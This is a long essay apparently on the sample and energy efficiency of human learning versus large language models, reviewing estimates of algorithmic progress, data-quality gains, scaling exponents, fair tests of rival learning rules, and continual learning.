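A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over thirty years, or 263,000 hours, it uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 59,000 times as much. Epoch starts with 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, which can each draw 700 watts. It then roughly doubles the power to cover other hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three-quarters of the result because chips seldom run at full power. The number of chip-hours comes from vague public statements by xAI, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, training would still have used thousands of times as much energy as the brain.

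The energy comparison does not depend on Carlsmith's estimate, because the brain's power is measurable. His estimate matters only for explaining the gap. The ratio of 59,000 is the product of two others, how many more operations Grok 4 took and how much more energy each one used:

| Brain's operations per second | Ratio of operations | Ratio of energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50,000 | 1.2 |
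| 10¹⁵ | 500 | 120 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 | 12,000 |

A better learning algorithm on the same chips can save energy only by reducing the number of operations. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, most of its energy advantage comes from its hardware, and replacing gradient descent on the same GPUs would capture little of that advantage. Neuromorphic chips would then be a more promising way to save energy than a new learning rule.

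Counting only the brain's energy use is also somewhat artificial. Based on the national totals that Epoch uses, an average American accounts for about 81 megawatt-hours of energy a year, including transport, heating and industry. That comes to about 2,400 megawatt-hours over thirty years, and Grok 4's training used only 130 times as much.

Models often need less energy than people to use what they have learned. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes. Someone who took ten minutes to write an equally good reply would use 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use substantially more energy than chatbots. If an agent hypothetically used a hundred times as much, it would use as much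 as a brain does in three hours, so the comparison would depend on how much time it saved its user.

### Many copies and many facts

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas every doctor has to go through medical school. If Grok 4 ran as a million copies, each copy's share of the training energy would be 310 kilowatt-hours, about 6 per cent of what a brain uses in thirty years. Estimates of what AI labour costs should divide the cost of training among the copies in the same way. Patel thinks this division explains why AI companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a profit.

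Dividing by the number of copies does not reduce the amount of data needed for training. A million copies still depend on one training set of 33 trillion tokens, and if doctors have recorded only 200 cases of a rare disease, copying the model does not add another. The undivided figure is more relevant to general intelligence.

Models also learn far more facts than any person does. If DeepSeek's model knew as much as a thousand specialists in different fields (a number chosen only for illustration), it would have trained on 60 to 800 times as much text per specialist as a person encounters in total. Cannell accepted that GPT-4 knew more than any individual, but thought it still lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. Breadth of knowledge probably explains a good part of the data gap, but it cannot explain all of it. BabyLM models learn from no more words than a person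 encounters, and they still fall short of children in conversation.

### Evolution as pretraining

Children may need fewer words than language models because of what they are born with. Frank mentions one theory that infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and another that the brain's wiring only steers them towards such knowledge quickly. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that "Humans are intelligent from the start", while AI can start very dumb and become very smart. On this view, evolution served as pretraining, and a fair comparison would include hundreds of millions of years of experience in the human total.

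Patel objects, much as Byrnes would, that the genome is too small to hold the result of such training. He thinks evolution found something more like good hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) and good loss functions (which determine what the brain tries to learn).

He is right about inherited facts, but a small amount of inherited information can replace a great deal of experience. Twenty bits are enough to pick one rule out of a million. If each noisy example carries only a thousandth of a bit about which rule is correct, a learner born with those twenty bits needs about 20,000 fewer examples. The genome has room for six billion bits, so evolution may well explain much of the human advantage. If it does, researchers might obtain the same advantage by building a few good assumptions into a neural network and keeping gradient descent. That would support the claim that current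 training is inefficient, but not the claim that a radically different method is needed.

Patel's second reply is stronger. He argues that even if trillions of tokens only bring a model level with a newborn, a pretrained model should then learn new skills with as little training as an educated person, and it doesn't. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even for polishing a Word file. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook exercise once or twice. However, a pretrained model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, as quickly as any person. It loses the skill when the prompt is removed, so the inefficiency seems to lie mostly in making new skills permanent. Sutton's complaint about frozen weights concerns the same weakness.

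### Eyes, hands and conversation

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Cannell assumes that people think at about ten tokens a second, which gives 10 billion over thirty years. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 3,300 times as many as 10 billion and 330 times as many as 100 billion. These gaps are much smaller than those for words alone, but there is no agreed way to convert what a person sees into tokens.

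Patel doubts that the senses matter much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows that people can do without sight or hearing, but not that a learner could do without all the senses, since a blind child still hears, handles objects and moves around. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing family may see as much language as other children hear.

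The gap is surprisingly small for video. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, only about eleven times the roughly 93,000 hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake, although the model learned to do little more than move cups and boxes. Patel makes the comparison for driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. He thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all sixteen years of earlier life count as training. Part of that difference must be due to the higher standard for self-driving cars, since a fleet has to drive better than new teenage drivers to be licensed.

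Current methods make poor use of sensory input when data is scarce. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text and images beat the baselines, and the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. The track's design may partly explain this, because entrants had to use ready-made descriptions of the images instead of training on the pictures. For a newer contest with more realistic material, researchers at Meta, Stanford and two other universities gave models about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and small children, according to Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*. Models that did well on tidy data sets did far worse on this footage.

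Frank's other candidate explanation is conversation. Adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say, while pretraining text isn't written for the model. BabyLM's Interaction track was meant to capture some of this, but its winner scored lower than GPT-BERT, which was trained without interaction. Frank also warns that psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while developers give models hard tasks with little help. He doesn't expect fairer tests to close the gap, though, because adults pass most of the models' tests despite having encountered only a tiny fraction as much text.

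### How close is the brain to physical limits?

If the brain is an inefficient computer, a machine could in principle be far more efficient than both brains and current models. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that biology is "simply not that efficient". Brains pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre to prepare it for the next signal. He calculated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at body temperature. He also thought its software could not be even 1 per cent efficient.

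Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each, nearly 7 million times the limit. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the ratio is about 70,000. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies between the two.

Cannell answers that this compares different operations. A synapse does something like a multiplication and an addition with continuously varying quantities, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a binary switch, and moving its signals takes energy too. He thinks brains are close to the best possible efficiency for conventional computing, leaving aside exotic designs such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits. His evidence is that chipmakers are running out of ways to shrink circuits and still haven't matched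 the brain's efficiency. The difference between a synapse and a switch is a good objection to any direct comparison with Landauer's limit, but the chipmakers' difficulties show only that the brain is hard to beat with present technology.

The answer matters less for the choice of learning method than either side's tone suggests. Physical limits restrict the energy per operation. If Cannell is right and the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, chips could become about 120 times as efficient as Grok 4's before matching the brain. Every learning method that could use the new chips would benefit. Commenters on his essay added that an AI need not be efficient to surpass people, since its owners could build one the size of a factory. Cannell conceded that energy would not be the main constraint on early general AI.

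The dispute over software is more relevant to a radically different approach. Yudkowsky offers no measurement to support his figure of 1 per cent. Cannell believes that intelligence depends mostly on the amount of training compute, and that evolution and deep-learning researchers found roughly the same algorithm. He estimates a thirty-year human "training run" at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations and predicted that general AI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4. Developers have since trained Grok 4 with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and people still disagree about whether such systems are generally intelligent. Cannell also says that other scaling curves may follow the present one, and he takes the brain as strong evidence that compute can be divided differently between size and experience. On his view, a different approach could need far less data than current models but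 is unlikely to need far less compute.

### A test with human amounts of data and compute

To find out whether the learning method is responsible for the data gap, researchers could give a model as many words as a person encounters and as much computation as a brain performs. With ten passes over 100 million words, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a network of about 125 trillion parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. At Epoch's estimated price for Grok 4 ($490 million for 5 × 10²⁶ operations), the computation would cost about $1 million. The engineering would be much harder, since storing the weights alone would take more than 3,000 H100s.

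The Chinchilla curve implies that such a network would perform poorly. If it could still learn an unfamiliar board game from a short explanation, as a schoolchild can, the data gap would no longer be a reason to abandon gradient descent. If it failed, even after researchers added a child's worth of video and the best built-in assumptions they knew, the critics' case would be stronger but still incomplete. Their strongest evidence would be a system with a different learning rule that passed the same test with the same experience and no more than 10²⁴ operations.

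## How much past changes of method have saved

Nobody has yet run that test on a rival learning rule. But researchers have changed the design of neural networks many times since 2012, and the results give some idea of how much a better method can save. Published estimates of the saving range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Much of it seems to come from one new architecture, one corrected rule for dividing up compute, and better training data, none of which replaced gradient descent.

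### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. Suppose one model reached some score in 2020 using 10²³ operations, and another reached the same score in 2022 using 10²². Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of ten in two years, or about 3.2 per year. A developer who used the full 10²³ operations in 2022 would have had an effective compute of 10²⁴, the number of operations needed to get the same performance with 2020 methods.

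Developers rarely train a new model just to match an old score. They use more compute and improve their methods at the same time, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual approach to the way economists measure technical progress. Economists estimate how much growth extra labour and capital can explain, and attribute the rest to technology. AI researchers likewise count any improvement that compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress, so the figure also includes the effects of anything they failed to measure.

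Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for size and data and added the passage of time:

loss = a ÷ parametersᵅ × e⁻ᵖᵗ + b ÷ dataᵝ × e⁻𐞥ᵗ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A positive p means that a network of the same size makes smaller errors each year, and a positive q means the same for a network trained on the same amount of data. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three.

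Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 implies that improvements of this kind had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, though no pair of models in the data showed a saving anywhere near that large. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period. Ho and colleagues warned that some recent inventions might do little for small models, and that their method could not distinguish better algorithms from better training text. The method also assumes that every laboratory is equally skilled at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as one ninth of the estimate.

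### From threefold to sixtyfold

Later estimates are higher, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a recipe but differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

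e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold savings per year, and the third gives a twentyfold saving. With only four models in each generation, the full range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving per year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an already reached score falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

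In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the yearly savings in the detailed results ranged from about 1.2 times to about 19,000 times, which suggested that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their ability and so made their successors look efficient. Removing both left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other criticisms still apply. Newer models often reason at length before answering, and the analysis ignores this extra computation. Their developers may also have trained them for the benchmarks. However, the two sides made similar forecasts for the following year. MIRI's author predicted a saving of about 20 times, and Shah predicted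 13 times.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | about 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MIRI | Matching earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because a follower can distil the existing model by training a new one to imitate it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Such savings matter to anyone worried about the spread of dangerous abilities, but they do not advance the most capable models.

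Some evidence points to slower progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 in total, over a period in which compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that falling prices for using models, adjusted for hardware, imply roughly the same rate of progress as the original estimate for pretraining.

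The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that new methods improve efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. But the two networks are recognisably similar, so it is hard to see which inventions could have produced such a large gain.

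### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing inventions by experiment. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with older or alternative versions and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. They relied on earlier studies for changes they could not test well.

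| Change | Saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule (how the step size varies in training) | almost none | experiment |
| Activation function (how a unit transforms its input) | small | experiment |
| Positional encoding (how the network represents word order) | small | experiment |
| Normalisation (keeping numbers within a workable range) | under 2× | experiment |
| Optimiser | under 2× | experiment |
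| Mixture of experts (using only part of the network per token) | about 2× | earlier studies |
| Tokeniser (how text is split into tokens) | about 1.7× | earlier studies, uncertain |
| Choice of data | up to 3× | earlier studies, uncertain |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold saving. When they tested all the changes together, the saving was only 7.9-fold, presumably because several of the changes solve overlapping problems. Adding the figures from earlier studies brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

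### Why the slope matters

The gap shrinks if some inventions save more at larger scales. On a scaling curve, the exponent sets how fast the error above the floor falls as compute grows. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some compute C, and their errors fall with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. When the steeper method uses a million times C, its error has fallen by a factor of

1,000,000^0.06 ≈ 2.3

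For the other method to improve by the same factor, it needs about 16 million times C, which is 16 times as much.

| Compute for the steeper method | Compute for the other method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| C ÷ 1,000 | C ÷ 4,000 | 0.25 |
| C | C | 1 |
| 1,000 × C | 4,000 × C | 4 |
| 1,000,000 × C | 16,000,000 × C | 16 |
| 10⁹ × C | 63 × 10⁹ × C | 63 |

If the exponents are equal, a method that cuts compute by a factor of three in a small experiment also does so in the largest training run. If they differ, a small experiment can be misleading. Someone who tested these two methods at a thousandth of C would conclude that the steeper one needed four times as much compute.

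Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. A transformer without four of the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements barely changed the exponent. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on it.

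The other invention that mattered more at scale was a corrected rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most extra compute into larger networks. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The older rule wastes little compute on small models, but more and more as they grow.

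Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations, the savings relative to an LSTM are:

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Corrected rule for size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

That is within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate of 22,000, and two inventions account for most of it. But the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments. Changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two inventions still dominate under this test, but the exact total is unreliable.

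Dependence on scale also makes a yearly rate of progress misleading. If researchers had stopped inventing anything after the transformer and only trained larger ones, their models would still appear to become more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary transformers.

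*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. In this case, capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithm, but quality above the level of the compute adds nothing, so a developer with 100 units of compute can never get past a capability of 10,000. But the paper adds that researchers who could not get more compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Byrnes hopes for a discovery of that kind, which the industry has had little reason to look for while compute kept growing.

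### How much came from better data

Better training text may explain as much of the saving as better networks. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The newest data saved a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe saved a factor of 3.7.

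The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The newest contained pages chosen by a program that had learned to predict which ones would improve a model. When Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, the saving grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the savings from changing each one alone would give 44, so here too the improvements overlap.

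Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large networks, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think that new architectures contributed mainly by making huge training runs possible. A technique that stops a giant network from breaking down halfway through training may save nothing in a small one. Their multiple-choice questions also favour certain kinds of text. Models trained on a varied collection that included scientific papers, code and legal opinions scored lower than those trained on the Reddit pages, although they might have been more useful to a lawyer or a programmer.

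Byrnes reached a similar division by guesswork in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that the saving of roughly 600 times might consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (data)

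He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the corrected scaling rule, changes to the learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. In 2025 Millidge saw signs that these savings were speeding up, as laboratories adopted new forms of attention and a new optimiser called Muon and got reinforcement learning to work.

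### Architectures tested side by side

Direct comparisons avoid some of the uncertainty in historical data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where a model has more context to use. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so their experiments may understate the transformer's advantage on long documents.

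*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including several transformer variants and a network that uses neither attention nor convolution. The best design at one size was not always the best at another, so a ranking at a single size is poor evidence about which design would perform best at frontier scale.

State-space models such as Mamba-2 use a running summary, as LSTMs did, but in a form that suits modern chips. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared them with transformers in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), using models with eight billion parameters and the same training data. Pure state-space models did well on many tasks but were worse than transformers at copying from the prompt and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks,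 by 2.65 points on average. This comparison is much fairer than most, but it covers only one model size, so it does not establish that the hybrid has a better scaling exponent.

In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues found that text diffusion models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary language models but needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the rates are equal, giving both kinds of model more compute would not close that gap. However, diffusion models can fill in several tokens at once, so a user may care more about their speed than about the compute needed to train them.

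None of these comparisons includes a new learning rule.

### Training with little data and plenty of compute

Most of this research was about saving compute, because developers had more text than they had the compute to train on. The results can differ when text is the scarce resource. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model learns almost as much from a second, third or fourth pass over its text as from new text, but that the benefit of further passes quickly shrinks.

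In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. Enlarging the network and repeating the text eventually made it memorise instead of generalise. To prevent this, they used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, at about 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the two techniques together would match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much data. They kept much of the benefit when they distilled the group into a single network an eighth of the size.

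A fivefold saving from such simple changes suggests that developers had neglected sample efficiency. But it is tiny compared with the several-thousandfold or larger gap in sample efficiency between people and language models. The two methods that Kim and colleagues combined were already well known, so their result does not show how much a more original method could add.

Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that diffusion models overtake ordinary language models when text is scarce and developers have enough compute for many passes over it. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same sentence. The best new entry in BabyLM's 100-million-word track that year was also a diffusion model. A method that wastes compute can therefore be the better choice when data runs out, even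 though it would lose a contest that measured only compute.

### What the savings imply about a replacement

Critics can fairly say that these results show how wasteful earlier neural networks were. A developer who called his methods close to the best possible in 2014 would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands at 2023 scale. Nobody has shown that today's methods are any closer to the limit.

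Defenders of current machine learning can reply that researchers removed the waste while keeping neural networks and gradient descent. The transformer is the best precedent for a sudden improvement from a new idea, but it could use the same chips and training procedure as the LSTM, and much of the same know-how. It therefore supports LeCun's case for new objectives and architectures more than it supports the case for replacing gradient descent.

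The evidence also weakens one argument against rival approaches. The earlier model of how far a rival would fall behind assumed that leading systems become three times as efficient each year through algorithms the rival cannot use. If Byrnes is right that changes to the learning algorithm raise efficiency by only 30 per cent a year, and most other gains come from data, a rival that also learns from text could share most of the progress. If it started out 100 times less efficient, it would be about 370 times less efficient after five years, rather than 24,300 times. A rival that learns without text would not benefit from better text collections, but a shortage of text would not hold it back.

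### Why a good rival might look bad

A new method usually gets less tuning than an old one. Gundlach and colleagues followed published advice for their LSTMs except on dropout, which randomly switches off units in training. One LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it, so following the advice would have made the network look much weaker. They report finding very little research on scaling LSTMs and say they cannot rule out better settings, since researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers.

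Researchers long believed that transformers trained much better with an optimiser called Adam than with plain gradient descent on small batches of data. Later work found that the right settings almost close the gap. Researchers could easily underrate an unfamiliar learning rule in the same way, and far fewer people would be looking for the mistake. The rule would also face the hardware lottery.

Small experiments add to the problem, because a method that starts out worse but improves faster with more compute looks like a failure in them. The researchers who recommended the wrong balance between model size and data in 2020 relied partly on models that were too small. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, concludes from a review of past inventions and some small tests that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop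 and validate.

This reasoning can be used to defend bad ideas as well as good ones, because the inventor of any failed method can say that it needs more tuning or more compute. Small-scale results should count in favour of a rival method if its error falls faster than the transformer's as both models grow. If its error falls at the same rate or more slowly, more compute is unlikely to help it catch up.

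### Designing a fair test

A fair test would train the rival and a modern transformer on the same text at five or more sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last. Specialists in each method would get the same tuning budget. Patel and Han offer a useful model for the details. They searched for good learning rates for most of their recipes, found the best balance between size and data for each combination, and repeated many runs with different random starting weights to measure how much results varied by chance.

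The organisers would have to count every operation, including any search at run time and the training of any teacher model. They should also report energy use and running time, with each method on the best chips available for it, because a method poorly suited to today's GPUs may take longer even if it needs fewer operations. A second round would fix the amount of training text at what a person encounters and let compute vary.

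Choosing a score is harder. Next-token loss would exclude a system that does not predict tokens, and a familiar benchmark would favor systems trained for it. Tasks written after both teams had finished training would avoid both problems. Some of these tasks should require learning from a few examples, since critics claim the largest advantage there.

Such a test is affordable if the method can use ordinary chips. It could consist of final runs from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ operations, with a hundred trial runs at each size, each using a twentieth of the final run's compute. At Epoch AI's estimated price per operation for training Grok 4, the computation would cost about $650,000 per method. A small laboratory would pay more per operation, and specialists' salaries would probably cost more than the computation.

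The curves would still need careful interpretation. Suppose the transformer reaches some error with 10¹⁹ operations and the rival needs 100 times as many. If their exponents are 0.05 and 0.06, the rival catches up only at 10³¹ operations, far more than any training run has used so far. If the rival's exponent exceeds the transformer's by as much as the transformer's exceeded the LSTM's, it catches up at about 10²⁶, less than Grok 4 used. But if that larger gap grew by a quarter, the crossing point would move to about 10²⁵, and if it shrank by a quarter, to nearly 10²⁸. The organisers should therefore publish a forecast for a run a hundred times larger than any in the test, and then carry out that run.

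## Whether current methods will get there first

A fair test of a rival method would take years, and AI companies will not wait for the result. Even if large neural networks waste most of the computation they use, they may reach general intelligence before anyone has a better method working. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they reach it in 2031 after $500 billion of spending, and that five years later a researcher finds an algorithm that could have done it for $10 million. Current methods would still have got there first. They would fail to do so only if they can't produce general intelligence, or if they become so expensive that companies give up before reaching it.

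### What became of earlier barriers

Neural networks have already got past several supposed barriers, including the limit on training data and model size. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sketches a slow scenario in which AI really has "hit a wall" in the simple scaling of data and model size, which drove progress from 2018 to 2023. Developers found other things to scale, chiefly reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning before an answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, reports that this time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. By May 2026, METR put the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and said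 its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Unfamiliar puzzles were another possible obstacle for current methods. People can solve all the games in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, but when the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in a run that cost $26,000.

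That score of 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the model each screen, carries out its moves and manages its memory. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and the foundation uses it to compare models from different companies. On the same day Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The gap comes from the difference between the harnesses, and only the lower score belongs in a comparison with other companies' models.

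Memory can affect these scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when two settings let it keep its past reasoning and compress long histories, with no change to its weights. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level of that game. Some of the rise since March may also come from better memory, but a large neural network with added memory still belongs to the current paradigm.

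OpenAI says that Sol also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. In October the company released solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to *AI #190*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. LeCun's doubts are strongest about the physical world, but current methods have had some success there too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. But in December Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that the newest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was less useful than its predecessor in many ways, though more intelligent.

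This record is a reason to distrust the next confident claim about what neural networks cannot do. But success at each of these tasks was fairly quick to check, and none required the system to spend years building up new knowledge.

### Learning after release

The most serious remaining objection is Sutton's point about frozen weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general AI, and perhaps the biggest. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, so new facts don't overwrite old skills. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. The article also says that to update a model, developers must retrain it on everything it knew. A reader called that an exaggeration,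 because developers can continue training an existing model without starting over.

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that no amount of imitation can supply the missing ability to keep learning. He imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The other program starts with random weights and improves by trial and error, changing its weights a million times. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights. Byrnes predicts that the transformer will not keep improving over the next ten million moves the way the original program would, because its fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would find the learning algorithm, but a transformer can only find something that its own layers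 can compute.

Many developers hope that notes and a longer context window (the text a model can consult while it writes) will replace weight changes. Byrnes proposes testing this by training a model on text with all linear algebra filtered out, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A transformer must work through this chain within its fixed number of layers, and it starts again with every token. A student might need months with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so she could later understand sentences that had baffled her at first.

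One commenter answered that a model need not understand everything in one pass. Each token it writes carries some result from its last layer back to its first, so it can reason through as many steps as it needs. It could write an explanation of matrices that suits its own early layers and then build on that. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing good explanations. Byrnes replied that such notes are just another textbook, and he thinks that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, its own notes couldn't either. This seems too strong, because each pass has to produce only the next small step, and a good summary can reduce the number of steps. But the commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, which nobody had run.

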